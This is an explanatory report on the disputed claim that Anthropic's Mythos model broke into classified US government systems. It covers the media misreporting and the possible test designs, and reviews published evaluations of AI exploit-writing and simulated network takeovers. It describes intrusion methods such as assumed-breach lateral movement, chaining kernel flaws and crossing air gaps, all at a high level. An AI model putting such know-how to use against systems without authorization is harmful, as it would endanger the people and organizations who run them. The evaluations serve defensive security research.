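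Warner made the remark at the June 11 hearing, which the official notice shows was an open session of the Banking Committee. Several outlets got the setting wrong. Security Affairs placed the remark at a Senate Intelligence Committee hearing. Black & White Path's *NSA Director Claims Anthropic’s Mythos Cracked Nearly All Classified Systems in Hours* placed it in a closed-door briefing and said Warner had quoted it publicly afterward.

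The confusion probably arose because Joshi had identified Warner by his post on the Intelligence Committee. The confusion makes the remark seem more authoritative than it was, since senators in a closed intelligence session might have been examining the test results themselves, but the senators on June 11 were discussing economic policy with four people from outside the government.

Warner spoke on June 11, but the published accounts do not give the date of the test. Mistaking June 11 for the test date would place the test one day before the government restricted Mythos, making a connection between the two look stronger than the evidence allows.

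The idea that Mythos attacked replicas also lacks a source. Virtual Uncle calls it "the credible reading" that the NSA used environments built to mirror its classified networks, and later describes the use of replicas as though it were established. The suggestion is reasonable, because testers often work on copies to avoid interrupting live systems. But neither Warner nor either official said in the published accounts that the NSA used replicas, and Joshi's official spoke of "internal networks", which sounds more like the real ones.

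Tom's Hardware similarly reported a guess in Joshi's first post as fact. Joshi had supposed that the result depended on Mythos working alongside other tools, and Tom's Hardware wrote that the testers had paired it "with other defensive tools". Joshi had not called the tools defensive or claimed to know which ones the testers used.

International Business Times UK added the words "during authorised testing" to its account of what Rudd had told Warner. Both officials said the testing was authorized, but no one has published evidence that Rudd used those words in the conversation. The wording matters because the dispute is partly about what Warner understood at the time. If Rudd had told him plainly that this was authorized testing, Warner could hardly have mistaken it for an intrusion.

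Straight Arrow then reported, relying on International Business Times, that the remark concerned an internal test. A reader of both articles might think that two newsrooms had established this independently.

The correction also changed as people repeated it. One Hacker News commenter wrote that Joshi had admitted leaving out some context, and presented as a quotation the claim that testers who already had access to the secret networks had worked faster with Mythos as part of their workflow. Another commenter objected that this was "not even remotely close" and posted the wording about Warner and Rudd. The first commenter's version plausibly describes a red-team exercise and may be true, but it does not appear in Joshi's posts as others have quoted them.

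### Why corrections travel less far

Sofia Rubinson, an editor at NewsGuard, which rates the credibility of news sources, told Straight Arrow that people are more likely to react emotionally to a claim in "definitive and dramatic terms". She said they often share such posts without questioning the source. She praised Joshi for speaking up, but said corrections "often do not go viral" and may never reach the people who believed the original.

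Rubinson was describing a general pattern. Straight Arrow doesn't report how many people saw the viral posts or Joshi's replies, so the size of the gap in this case is unknown. But Rubinson's explanation fits the wording well. "NSA confirms a breach" makes sense on its own, while to understand the correction, a reader has to know who Warner and Rudd are, what a red-team exercise is and why finding a vulnerability differs from exploiting it.

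The timing of the corrections made the problem worse. Joshi posted his first clarification the weekend the claim was spreading, but he could offer only his own judgment that people should not take it literally. The official did not distinguish between finding vulnerabilities and exploiting them until June 23, after the busiest days of sharing. By then, people following the story closely had seen one correction about missing caveats and perhaps another about Warner's misunderstanding. Each correction included information the others lacked, so people had no single corrected version to share.

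The last correction did reach other outlets. Because the Associated Press supplies articles to other newsrooms, its report appeared on the website of a Seattle television station, in a Winnipeg newspaper and in the security press, under a headline about vulnerabilities. TechRadar's *Vulnerabilities uncovered in secret US government systems and software* drew on the report and used a similarly careful headline, but it called Warner "another witness" to Mythos's ability to break into protected systems and said he had testified. Warner was repeating what Rudd had told him and, as far as anyone has reported, had not seen any of the test himself.

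## What the test on classified systems may have involved

Nobody who took part in the test has described it publicly under their own name, so any reconstruction has to start from a few sentences by anonymous officials and earlier reporting on the NSA's use of Mythos.

### How the NSA came to use Mythos

By April 16, nine days after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, the White House and the company were discussing how federal agencies might use it, according to Axios' *Trump officials negotiating access to Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* (2026). The Pentagon had designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk in March, but officials who disliked the company conceded that its tools could help national security, or harm it in the wrong hands.

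Three days later, Axios reported, citing two sources, that the NSA, part of the Defense Department, was already using the model. One of the sources said that other parts of the department were using it too. A source also said the agency was among about 40 organizations with access, of which Anthropic had named only 12. That would explain how the NSA could work through Project Glasswing without appearing on the program's public list of partners.

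Axios had not learned what the NSA was doing with Mythos. It reported only that other organizations were mostly using it to scan their own systems for exploitable flaws. The CyberSec Guru's *The Mythos/NSA Breach Claim*, a blog post from June 21, wrongly credited Axios with reporting that the NSA was doing this too. This is a reasonable guess about an agency that helps protect classified networks.

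The first description of actual work came on May 1, in *NSA Tests Anthropic's Mythos Model on Microsoft Security Flaws* (Curry, 2026). It summarized a Bloomberg report that the NSA was using Mythos to look for flaws in Microsoft software and comparing the model with its other tools. The model's speed and efficiency had reportedly impressed the agency. Officials did not tell Bloomberg which bugs Mythos had found or whether the NSA already knew about them.

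This work could have been an early part of the test on classified systems or a separate project. Classified networks run Windows, but an agency can look for flaws in Windows on a laptop that isn't connected to any of them.

### Anthropic's engineers inside the agency

In early June, the *Financial Times* reported that about half a dozen Anthropic engineers were working inside the NSA. They were helping the agency use Mythos and customize it for "specialized applications", according to Tom's Hardware's *NSA using Claude Mythos for 'offensive cyber operations,' report claims*. People familiar with the arrangement told the *Financial Times* they expected the model to be useful for getting into the networks of countries such as China or Iran. They did not know whether the engineers were helping with any live operation.

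Tom's Hardware took "specialized applications" to mean tailoring Mythos to particular kinds of attack. The phrase could also cover defensive work, such as adapting the model to the software on the agency's own networks.

Testing your own network and breaking into a foreign one require many of the same techniques, but a defender who finds a flaw wants to repair it, while an attacker wants the target to remain unaware of it. The reports about China and Iran therefore reveal little about the test on American systems, and that test is not evidence that the NSA has used Mythos abroad.

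The two kinds of work may also fall under different agreements. A later Tom's Hardware article described the engineers' work as part of Project Glasswing. But Anthropic had said it would supply Mythos only to organizations that would use it for defense, and infiltrating a foreign network is hard to call defensive. One of Defense One's sources thought the NSA might still be able to use earlier versions of the model under prior arrangements after the June restrictions. If so, the agency may also have had access to Mythos outside Glasswing.

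No published account reports that the embedded engineers took part in the test on classified systems. But they knew the model and already worked in the agency, so they would have been obvious people to ask, and the Associated Press's official said that Anthropic had taken part. If they did help, the agencies used Mythos under unusually favorable conditions, perhaps in a customized form, and another organization using the standard model might not match the result.

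### What officials have disclosed

One anonymous official spoke to the Associated Press, whose report appears in SecurityWeek, and one spoke to Shashank Joshi of *The Economist*. Between them they supplied these details:

- Anthropic and US intelligence agencies ran the tests together, through Project Glasswing.
- They tested highly sensitive and secure government computer systems, which Joshi's official called internal networks.
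- Joshi's official described the work as part of a red-team effort.
- Mythos identified certain vulnerabilities within hours, according to the Associated Press's official.

Neither official gave a date. The tests must have produced results before Warner spoke on June 11, and they almost certainly didn't begin until Anthropic gave the NSA access, probably in April. That leaves about two months in which they could have taken place.

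The Next Web wrote that no one had claimed Mythos had compromised any real system. The two officials made no such claim, but Warner did if he chose the words "broke into" carefully and meant working systems. So it is still possible that Mythos got into some.

### What they have left out

Before the Associated Press published its report, The CyberSec Guru noted that there was no incident report, no technical bulletin from the NSA or CISA, and no independent confirmation of the method or scope. The blogger thought a red-team exercise was plausible but could not verify it. Two days later, the official confirmed that a test had taken place but did not provide most of the other missing information.

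No one has named the systems or said how many the testers chose. A number alone would not show how large the test was, because a "system" can be a worldwide network with thousands of computers or three computers in a locked room. The way the testers chose systems would also affect the results, since testers who began with the oldest networks would expect to find more flaws than testers who picked at random.

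The officials also didn't say whether Mythos worked on live systems or copies, or what the testers gave it at the start. Finding a flaw within hours is much easier with the full source code, a network diagram and a valid password than with only a network address.

How much human help Mythos had is equally uncertain. Adrian Sanabria, a security specialist quoted in IANS's *Mythos Finds Security Flaws on Govt Systems, Experts Warn Against Hype* (2026), argued in late June that an expert has to direct Mythos before it finds significant problems. Sanabria based this on what had become public in the model's first months, which did not include the details of this test. But the NSA has many such experts. If they pointed Mythos toward the most suspicious parts of each system, "within hours" is how long a skilled team took using the model, and Mythos alone might have taken longer.

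It is also unclear how serious the flaws were. "Certain vulnerabilities" could refer to anything from a bug that lets users crash their own word processor to one that gives an intruder access to every file on a server.

No official has said whether anyone repaired the vulnerabilities. An agency can fix software that it wrote itself, but the manufacturer of a commercial product usually has to write the fix, so someone has to tell the manufacturer about the flaw. The US government has a formal procedure, the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, for deciding whether to disclose a newly discovered flaw or keep it secret for intelligence work. The NSA could have a reason to keep a flaw in Windows secret, since foreign governments run Windows too, but that would leave American systems exposed to anyone else who found it.

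### Scanning source code

The simplest possibility is that the agencies gave Mythos the code of programs used on classified networks and asked it to look for flaws. The model would read the code, look for places where a program handles input unsafely, and describe each suspected flaw. It might also run a private copy of the program to check whether the flaws are real. It could do all of this without connecting to a classified network.

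A code scan would fit what the Associated Press's official said very well, because it can produce a list of vulnerabilities within hours without showing whether any of them could be exploited in a real system. It would also resemble the work on Microsoft software that Bloomberg had reported. By July, CISA was using Mythos to scan government code repositories, according to iTnews' *US cyber agency using Mythos to audit government code*. That was another agency's project, but it shows that the government had a use for this kind of scan.

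A code scan could also explain "almost all" if it found a flaw in software that most of the networks share. Even the NSA's classified internal network, NSA Net, appears to use common public software. In November 2026, it suffered outages for at least two days. Matishak (2026) reported in *NSA continues response to interruptions in classified internal network* that the Director of National Intelligence, Jay Clayton, attributed the outages to maintenance affecting PHP, a programming language behind much of the public web.

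But a code scan does not fit the other statements well. Joshi's official spoke of red-teaming and internal networks, and few people would describe reading source code in those terms. If Mythos had only scanned code, Warner's "broke into" would be wrong, because Mythos would not have entered any system.

### Starting from inside the network

Red teams often start with access that a real attacker would first have to obtain. In an "assumed breach" test, the system's owner gives the testers an ordinary employee's account on one computer and asks how far they can get.

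Mythos would first look for other machines the computer could reach, then identify the software they ran. Next, it would try to exploit a flaw or a weak password on one of them. If that succeeded, it could use the permissions and stored passwords on the second machine to reach a third. An intruder who starts with a clerk's account can sometimes gain an administrator's control of the whole network this way.

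For this, Mythos would need a way to send commands inside the network. A model on Anthropic's ordinary servers can't do that across an air gap. The agencies would have had to run Mythos on secure computers inside the network, or have staff carry information out and type its suggestions in by hand. The Next Web reported that the NSA was authorized to keep using Mythos on classified networks, which makes it more plausible that the agencies ran it inside.

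An attack from the inside best matches the published statements as a whole. Such an attack is a form of red-teaming, it tests internal networks, and a tester who took control of a server this way would naturally say "we broke in". It also fits the Associated Press account if Mythos found the flaws within hours but exploiting them took longer, or if the attack succeeded on only some of the systems.

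The main difficulty is that an AI model trying exploits on a live network can crash a server that intelligence officers are using. The agencies could have reduced this risk by requiring a person to approve each step, but then the result would again depend partly on human judgment. They could also have avoided testing on live systems.

### Attacking a replica

A replica is a separate set of computers with the same software and settings as the original, so a model can crash it without interrupting anyone's work.

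Neither official mentioned a replica. Tom's Hardware wrote of "highly specific simulated environmental conditions", but it was paraphrasing Joshi's post, which did not contain the word "simulated", so the phrase is not evidence that a replica was used.

The officials' wording could also describe a test on copies. Someone who has tested an exact copy of a network may well say they tested the network, especially in a short conversation with a reporter. Warner's wording fits copies too, since Mythos could have broken into them.

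If the test used replicas, how well its results apply to the real systems depends on how closely the replicas match them. A flaw in the operating system would be present in both. A fresh copy would probably lack weaknesses that develop through daily use, such as shared passwords and forgotten servers. But it may also have no security staff watching it, which would make an attack easier. A test on replicas could therefore understate or exaggerate the danger to the real systems.

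### Breaking in from outside

Mythos is very unlikely to have started on the public internet and got into one secret network after another, as people who wrote that it had "hacked the NSA" imagined. The main reason has little to do with how good Mythos is.

An attacker has to get data to a computer to exploit a flaw in it, and an air gap blocks the route from the internet. Jake Williams, another of the specialists IANS quoted, said classified networks offer attackers very little because "you first have to get on the network to exploit anything".

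Attackers can get around an air gap, but only slowly. They might infect a USB drive and wait for an employee to carry it inside, or bribe someone who works there. A model's speed can't shorten the wait, so the reported time of "hours" is evidence against an outside attack. To break into almost all classified systems that quickly from the internet, Mythos would have needed working connections into almost all of them, and air gaps exist to prevent such connections.

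One or two systems could conceivably be reached from outside, through a guard device or a cable that someone has connected to the wrong network. Neither official described such a route, and both said the work was authorized.

### Why flaws behind an air gap still matter

Only authorized users could exploit the flaws behind a perfect air gap, but some of those users are dangerous. Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor, copied a large number of secret documents in 2013 without needing an outside connection. A flaw that turns an ordinary account into an administrator's account would give someone in that position access to far more.

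Attackers can also get in through suppliers. In 2020, the security firm FireEye discovered that attackers had hidden malicious code in updates from SolarWinds, a company whose software many federal agencies used to manage their networks. The US government later attributed the operation to Russian intelligence. The government networks known to have been compromised were unclassified. But staff also have to bring updates into classified networks, and they could carry in tampered code without knowing it.

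Once an intruder gets into one machine by any of these routes, flaws on the other machines determine how far the intrusion spreads. In the 2008 infection that began with a flash drive, a five-person team found 1,500 pieces of Russian malware on a classified Defense Department system, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Four NSA Directors Address American Offensive Cyber Power* (2026). General Keith Alexander, a former NSA director, said it took 42 hours to contain and patch the breach.

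An air gap also does little to stop an enemy from finding flaws in commercial software. A foreign intelligence service with a model like Mythos can buy the same operating system, search its own copy for flaws and prepare an exploit. It then only has to get the finished exploit across the gap.

For these reasons, Aaron Turner, also quoted by IANS, recommended further segmenting classified networks, which means dividing them into parts that can't communicate freely. He wanted the strictest isolation for systems whose owners can't update them as fast as AI may produce exploits. Segmentation doesn't fix the flaws, but it limits how much an intruder can reach from the first machine they compromise.

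### An invented example with 20 systems

Suppose a government agency lets a red team use an AI model to examine 20 classified systems. The numbers here are invented, and nobody has published the real ones.

The model finds at least one flaw in 18 of the systems. The testers then try to exploit the flaws. They fail on 12 of those systems because a second check blocks the attack or the vulnerable feature is turned off. On the other six, they exploit a flaw and gain access they should not have.

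They next ask which of the six an outsider could have attacked. Five have no connection that an outsider could use. The sixth accepts files from a less secret network, and a specially prepared file would trigger the flaw.

| What the testers count | Systems, out of 20 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| At least one flaw | 18 | 90% |
| A flaw that works in practice | 6 | 30% |
| A working flaw that an outsider can reach | 1 | 5% |

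The model found flaws in almost all of the systems, but the testers got into fewer than a third of them. An outside hacker could not have gotten into 19 of the 20.

Finding flaws and breaking in can also take different amounts of time. For example, the model might have found the flaws in all 18 systems in five hours, while the testers needed another two weeks to get six of them to work. If a general then told a senator that the model had "got almost all of them in hours", the general would have meant the discoveries, but the senator could easily have thought it meant the break-ins.

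The number of different flaws can also be smaller than the number of vulnerable systems. If 15 of the 18 systems had the same flaw in the same operating system, and the other three each had a different one, the model would have found only four flaws. An official could then accurately say that it had identified "certain vulnerabilities", and a senator could accurately say that almost all of the systems were vulnerable.

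The example shows that Warner's statement and the officials' could come from the same results. It doesn't show that the real test went the same way. Mythos may have broken into 18 of 20 systems, in which case Warner was right.

### A strong model or weak systems

Even if people had the real numbers, they would disagree about what caused them. A high count could mean that Mythos is exceptionally good at finding flaws or that the systems had many flaws that were easy to find.

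Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, has made the second argument about defense software in general. He said the department relies on a patchwork of often antiquated systems with sloppy code, according to Breaking Defense's *Top Pentagon tech officials optimistic Mythos-style AI tools will improve cyber defense*. "Those vulnerabilities have always existed," he said, and called Mythos "just slightly ahead" of models that other companies would soon release. More than 100 security experts and executives who opposed the June restrictions similarly wrote in a letter that the Mythos models were good at finding and weaponizing flaws but "not uniquely good".

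Michael and the letter's signers both had reasons to play down the model. Michael's department was in court with Anthropic, and he had publicly called the company's chief executive a liar. The signers wanted the government to lift its restrictions, which are harder to justify if other models can do the same work. Their claims may still be right, but they aren't evidence about the particular systems in the test. Michael was speaking about software across the department, and the letter, as the Associated Press described it, drew on the signers' experience with other models.

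IANS presented the test as a sign that AI speeds up the discovery of flaws in old and custom-built systems that are hard to modernize. Neither official said that the flaws Mythos found were in such systems. If they were, that would be significant, because Schneier and Lie expected the model to be weakest on that kind of software.

The argument that the test showed a strong model depends mainly on the comparison with "weeks". If skilled people with the same access would have needed weeks to find the same flaws, Mythos contributed a great deal, even if the agencies had maintained their systems badly. Nobody has said whether such people tried. Katherine Sutton, the Pentagon's assistant secretary for cyber policy, used a similar phrase for a different task when she said that the department repairs flaws "at human speed, in weeks to days". Rudd may also have been making a general contrast rather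 than reporting a measurement.

Both explanations can be true. A flaw may have sat in a program for 20 years because no one had time to read the code, until a model could read it quickly. Michael came close to saying this when he added that the flaws could now be found, patched and exploited faster.

A controlled comparison would show how much each explanation contributes. In the invented example, the agency could run an ordinary vulnerability scanner and an older AI model on the same 20 systems, with the same access. If these tools found flaws in 17 of the 18 vulnerable systems, the systems' poor condition would explain most of Mythos's results. If they found flaws in only three, Mythos's abilities would explain most of them. A comparison with a human red team given the same starting access would show what the model adds to people's work.

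The history of each flaw would help too. If the agency had never installed a fix that the manufacturer released a year earlier, its maintenance was at fault. A flaw that had survived repeated expert reviews would be much better evidence of the model's skill. The NSA may already have some of this information, since it reportedly compared Mythos with its other tools on Microsoft software, but it has not published the results.

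## What published tests show Mythos can do

The NSA has kept its results secret, but Anthropic, several of its partners and the British government have published tests of the same model line. In some, testers gave the model a program's source code and asked it to find flaws. In others, they placed it on a simulated company network and told it to take control. The classified test may have resembled either. Nearly all the published results are for Mythos Preview, which is probably the version the agencies used.

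### Anthropic's tests in April 2026

Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) described a month of testing inside Anthropic in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, published the day the company announced the model. They put a program and its source code in a container, a software environment isolated from the internet and other systems, and asked Mythos Preview in a short paragraph to find a security vulnerability. The model read the code, ran the program to test suspected vulnerabilities and wrote a report. Many copies worked in parallel on different files, and another copy filtered out reports of trivial bugs.

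The best-known result is a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security. An attacker could use it to crash any OpenBSD machine that answers ordinary network traffic. About a thousand runs on OpenBSD cost less than $20,000 in total and produced several dozen other findings. The run that found this flaw cost under $50, but nobody could have known in advance which run would succeed.

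Crashing a machine does not let an attacker read its contents, so finding a flaw like this on a classified network would have been serious but not a break-in.

Mythos went further with FreeBSD, a related operating system. After several hours of scanning, and with no human help beyond the initial request, it found a 17-year-old flaw and wrote an exploit that lets someone without an account take complete control of a server. So Mythos can sometimes find a flaw and write an exploit for it within hours. The official cited by the Associated Press would not say that it had done this on the classified systems. The FreeBSD case was also unusually easy, because the protections that normally block such an exploit happened not to cover that part of the system.

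Mythos Preview had more trouble exploiting Linux, which classified networks also run. It found many flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of the system, that an attacker could trigger from another machine. The kernel's several layers of defense kept it from exploiting any of them, even after several thousand scans. When it started with an ordinary user's account, it combined two, three or four flaws into a working exploit in nearly a dozen cases. These results make an attack from inside a classified network, starting with an employee's account, more plausible than a remote one.

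Carlini and colleagues also reported that the model wrote exploits in hours that expert testers said would have taken them weeks. Two months later, Warner attributed almost the same comparison to Rudd. If Rudd was also talking about writing exploits, Warner's "broke into" was closer to the truth than the later corrections suggest. But Rudd, or whoever briefed him, may have picked up the phrase from Anthropic.

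Some Anthropic engineers with no security training asked Mythos for an exploit in the evening and had a working one the next morning. This is hard to reconcile with Adrian Sanabria's view that an expert has to direct Mythos before it finds anything significant. However, the engineers worked for the company that built the model, and their colleagues had already developed a good way of running it.

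Source code may not have been essential either. Anthropic reported finding flaws in closed-source browsers and operating systems, and writing exploits for them, after the model reconstructed plausible source code from the finished programs. The agencies could have searched commercial software in the same way without the manufacturer's help.

Outsiders could check little of this in April because more than 99% of the flaws were still unpatched and Anthropic was withholding their details. Anthropic published cryptographic fingerprints of some reports so that anyone can later confirm it had those reports at the time. The fingerprints can't show how often the model failed or how typical the published examples were.

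### The 271 Firefox flaws

Mozilla provided evidence from outside Anthropic. It announced that Firefox 150 included fixes for 271 vulnerabilities that an early version of Mythos Preview had identified (quoted in Schneier on Security's *Claude Mythos Has Found 271 Zero-Days in Firefox*, 2026). An earlier collaboration using Claude Opus 4.6 had led to 22 security fixes in Firefox 148.

This is better evidence than a list of suspected flaws, because the browser's developers thought all 271 were worth fixing. Outsiders have a harder time judging how serious the flaws were, since most did not get their own entries in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities.

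Mozilla has not published a comparison in which both models searched the same code with the same budget, so the increase from 22 to 271 flaws doesn't show that Mythos Preview is twelve times as good at finding them. A larger search would have found more flaws with either model.

In a closer comparison, Anthropic gave Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview vulnerabilities that Opus 4.6 had found in Firefox's JavaScript engine, the component that runs the code in web pages, and asked each model to write working exploits. Opus 4.6 succeeded twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times. Because the flaws were already known, the test did not measure the models' ability to find them.

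Firefox's chief technology officer, Bobby Holley, wrote that "Defenders finally have a chance to win, decisively," according to TechRepublic's *Mozilla Fixes 271 Firefox Bugs Using Anthropic’s Mythos AI* (2026). His optimism makes more sense for an organization like Mozilla, which owns its code and can release a new version, than for an agency that depends on a manufacturer's fix.

The Firefox result makes it easy to believe that Mythos found flaws in the commercial software on classified networks, even software that experts had reviewed for years. It provides no evidence about programs the agencies wrote themselves.

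### From 23,019 candidates to 75 patches

Anthropic also used Mythos Preview to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects. By May 22 it had 23,019 "candidates", which Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines as every distinct crash or vulnerability hypothesis before anyone has checked it. The company's update on Project Glasswing that day gave these figures for the ones that mattered most:

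| Stage, May 22, 2026 | Number |
|---|---|
| Candidates of any severity | 23,019 |
| Candidates the model rated high or critical | 6,202 |
| Those that people had checked | 1,752 |
| Checked and real | 1,587 |
| Checked, real, and high or critical | 1,094 |
| High or critical flaws reported to maintainers | 530 |
| Reported flaws that maintainers had patched | 75 |

Much of the drop came from a shortage of people to check the candidates. Six outside security firms did most of the checking, and they had not yet gotten to 4,450 of the 6,202 candidates that the model rated as serious.

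Of the 1,752 supposedly serious flaws that had been checked, 1,094 (62%) were as serious as the model had estimated, 493 (28%) were real but less serious, and 165 (9%) were false alarms.

Anthropic applied the 62.4% rate of confirmed serious flaws to all 6,202 candidates and estimated that the scan would yield nearly 3,900 serious flaws. This assumes that the unchecked candidates resemble the checked ones, but the firms did not check a random sample, since Anthropic prioritizes the findings it considers most serious. The rates also can't be applied to the other 16,817 candidates, which the model had rated medium or low.

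The model's severity ratings looked less reliable as more people checked them. In April, Anthropic's contractors agreed exactly with the model's rating in 89% of 198 reports. In the larger May group, 69% of the real flaws that the model had rated high or critical kept one of those ratings after review. The two figures measure slightly different things, but an agency that relied on the April figure would probably have overestimated how many serious flaws it had.

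The 530 reported flaws include 175 that Anthropic sent to maintainers without checking, because some maintainers had asked for unfiltered reports, so the 530 are not simply a subset of the 1,094 confirmed flaws. Across all severities, Anthropic had reported 1,596 flaws to 281 projects and knew of 97 patches, according to dashboard text copied to a security mailing list in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026).

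Anthropic gave three reasons for the low number of patches. Most of the reports were recent, and maintainers normally have 90 days before the details become public. Some maintainers fix flaws without announcing it, so Anthropic may have missed those patches. Maintainers were also overloaded, and some had asked Anthropic to slow down. Serious flaws took two weeks to patch on average.

If the agencies counted what Mythos had found within hours, probably few people had checked those flaws. The open-source results suggest that most would have been real, but many less dangerous than they first looked.

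### The November figures and their critics

By November 2, Mythos and other Claude models had found 37,966 candidate vulnerabilities (Anthropic, 2026). Outside firms had reviewed 6,376 of them and confirmed 6,009, or 94.2%. Anthropic had reported 5,087 flaws to maintainers, who had patched 629, or 12%, up from 6% in May.

Patrick Garrity, a researcher at the security company VulnCheck, called the results a "staggering failure" in *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026). He counted only 217 fixes, along with about 1,650 duplicates and 419 findings that Anthropic had withdrawn. He also traced 442 entries in the public vulnerability catalogue, about 0.5% of the year's total, to Anthropic and found that attackers had used only two of them.

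The figure of 217 is less damning than it looks. It comes from Anthropic's ledger of individual findings. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Dashboard Lists 37,966 Vulnerability Candidates, 6,009 Confirmed Valid* (2026) treats that ledger separately from the dashboard, which showed 629 patches on the same date. Neither covers the repairs that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco make to their own products. Cornelißen's *Glasswing* (2026), a German review of the dispute, made this point and concluded that Garrity's criticism was partly sound and partly based on a misreading of Anthropic's numbers.

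Garrity also questioned how the share of valid findings could rise while duplicates were accumulating. This can happen because Anthropic counts a flaw as valid if it is real, even when someone else has already reported it or the maintainer doesn't intend to fix it. The 94.2% therefore overstates how much useful new information maintainers received. Anthropic recommends the number of patches as a more reliable, though slow, measure of impact.

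A duplicate would still have been worth reporting in the classified test if nobody had repaired the flaw, because an intruder could use it. But duplicates also show that other people and tools were finding some of the same flaws. In June, VulnCheck noted that the security startup AISLE had found and fixed a flaw in OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, well before Anthropic reported it.

The low number of flaws used in attacks is weak evidence that Mythos is harmless. Anthropic gives maintainers time to repair a flaw before publishing the details, so there would be few attacks if the program worked. The number also doesn't measure what attackers would do if they had the model.

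Garrity's criticism about human labor is harder to answer. In October, Anthropic began sending unreviewed bug reports to open-source projects that opted in (Kovacs, 2026, *Anthropic Fast-Tracks AI Bug Reports to OSS Maintainers*). This gets reports out faster but leaves maintainers to check them. The maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, found that 19 of 34 published reports did not describe vulnerabilities, confirmed six as low severity, and had not yet assessed the other nine.

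curl is a difficult test, because it is one of the most heavily audited programs in the world and most of its easy flaws are gone. An agency scanning neglected software would probably get a higher proportion of real findings. It would still need people who understood that software to check the reports, and on a classified network those people would also need security clearances.

### How much better Mythos was than earlier models

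On June 11, the day Warner spoke, the research group Epoch AI published *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), a review of the public evidence. It combined about 15 benchmarks, most of which measure the ability to write exploits. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the previous trend, with a 90% confidence interval of three to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead.

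Epoch AI was much less certain that Mythos Preview was a large advance in finding flaws. At 21 major organizations, the number of newly recorded serious vulnerabilities was 142% above the 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Project Glasswing had paid for far more searching than usual, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with the same spending.

There was some evidence that other models would have found the flaws Anthropic had showcased. AISLE said that even small, freely available models could recognize several of them. When curl's maintainers tried Mythos Preview in the spring, after other AI tools had already scanned the code, it found one low-severity flaw and raised four false alarms. The lead maintainer saw no evidence that it was better at finding flaws than the earlier tools. The security experts' June letter similarly described the Mythos models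 as "not uniquely good".

Recognizing a flaw that someone has already found is easier than searching an entire operating system for it, so AISLE's result is weaker than it first sounds. Several companies that had used Mythos Preview were also more impressed than curl's maintainers. Mozilla compared the model to elite human researchers, although it had not discovered any new types of flaw. Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, found 2,000 bugs with it and judged its false-alarm rate better than human testers'.

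Fewer false alarms are valuable in themselves when a tool produces more reports than a team can check. A team that can check 100 reports a week would find 90 real flaws with a tool that is right 90% of the time, but only 30 with one that is right 30% of the time.

The official who spoke to the Associated Press confirmed that Mythos found "certain vulnerabilities" in government systems within hours, but not that it exploited them. If Epoch AI is right, other models could probably have found them that quickly too, but exploiting them as fast would have been much more unusual in the spring of 2026.

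### Tests on simulated company networks

Finding a flaw in one program is only part of breaking into a network. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, tests models on the whole process in simulated networks called "cyber ranges".

In April, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported results from The Last Ones, a simulated attack on a small company network. The attack has 32 steps, from exploring the network to taking it over completely, and AISI estimated that human experts would need about 20 hours to finish it. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete all the steps, which it did in three of ten attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model.

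AISI gave Mythos Preview access to the network at the start and told it to attack. The network had no active defenders or defensive software, and the model faced no penalty for actions that would normally set off alarms. AISI concluded that the model could attack "small, weakly defended and vulnerable enterprise systems" on its own once it had access. AISI could not say whether the model would succeed against a well-defended network.

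Help Net Security's *Testing reveals Claude Mythos’s offensive capabilities and limits* reported that the model "can't reliably execute autonomous attacks on hardened networks". The claim was plausible but unproven, because AISI had not tested the model on a hardened network.

Mythos Preview also failed to complete Cooling Tower, a range designed around industrial equipment. It got stuck on the ordinary office computers before reaching that equipment, so the failure is weak evidence about its skill with industrial systems.

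AISI then received a newer version of the same model. In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that this version completed The Last Ones in six of ten attempts and Cooling Tower in three of ten. Ten attempts are too few to measure a success rate precisely, so the increase from three to six completions of The Last Ones could be chance, but the first completions of Cooling Tower make a real improvement more likely.

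According to Epoch AI, the organizations in Project Glasswing received the stronger version. If the NSA did too, the May results better show what its version could do.

The published tests make an attack from inside a classified network quite believable. Their starting conditions were similar to those of an assumed-breach test, and Mythos Preview often took over the whole network without help. But it failed in four of ten attempts on a small network with no one defending it. It would probably have needed repeated attempts, human help or very weak targets to get into "almost all" of a large group of systems.

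The comparison between hours and weeks is also hard to interpret, because human experts would need only an estimated 20 hours to take over a network as small as The Last Ones. If "weeks" meant the time people need for a full break-in, the classified networks must have been larger or harder to break into, or the human testers must have been working through several of them.

### OpenAI's models and Zero Energy

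By May, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had completed The Last Ones in three of ten attempts, matching Mythos Preview's April result. Warner had not yet said anything about classified systems.

Simulated networks have become more like real ones since then. AISI worked with Britain's National Cyber Security Centre to build harder ranges, and Zero Energy is the hardest so far. *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), a report by AISI's Cyber and Autonomous Systems team, describes it as a company network whose design had been through a security review. Unlike The Last Ones, it has no route that the designers left open on purpose, so a model has to find one they did not know about.

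AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported on December 1 that both OpenAI models took over the network in every completed run.

| Range | Model | Successful runs |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Mythos Preview, April test | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | Mythos Preview, newer version | 3 of 10 |
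| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run stopped because of an unrelated infrastructure fault, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). Twelve successes in twelve attempts are strong evidence that the model is reliable on this network, and they rule out a true success rate below about 78% at the 95% confidence level.

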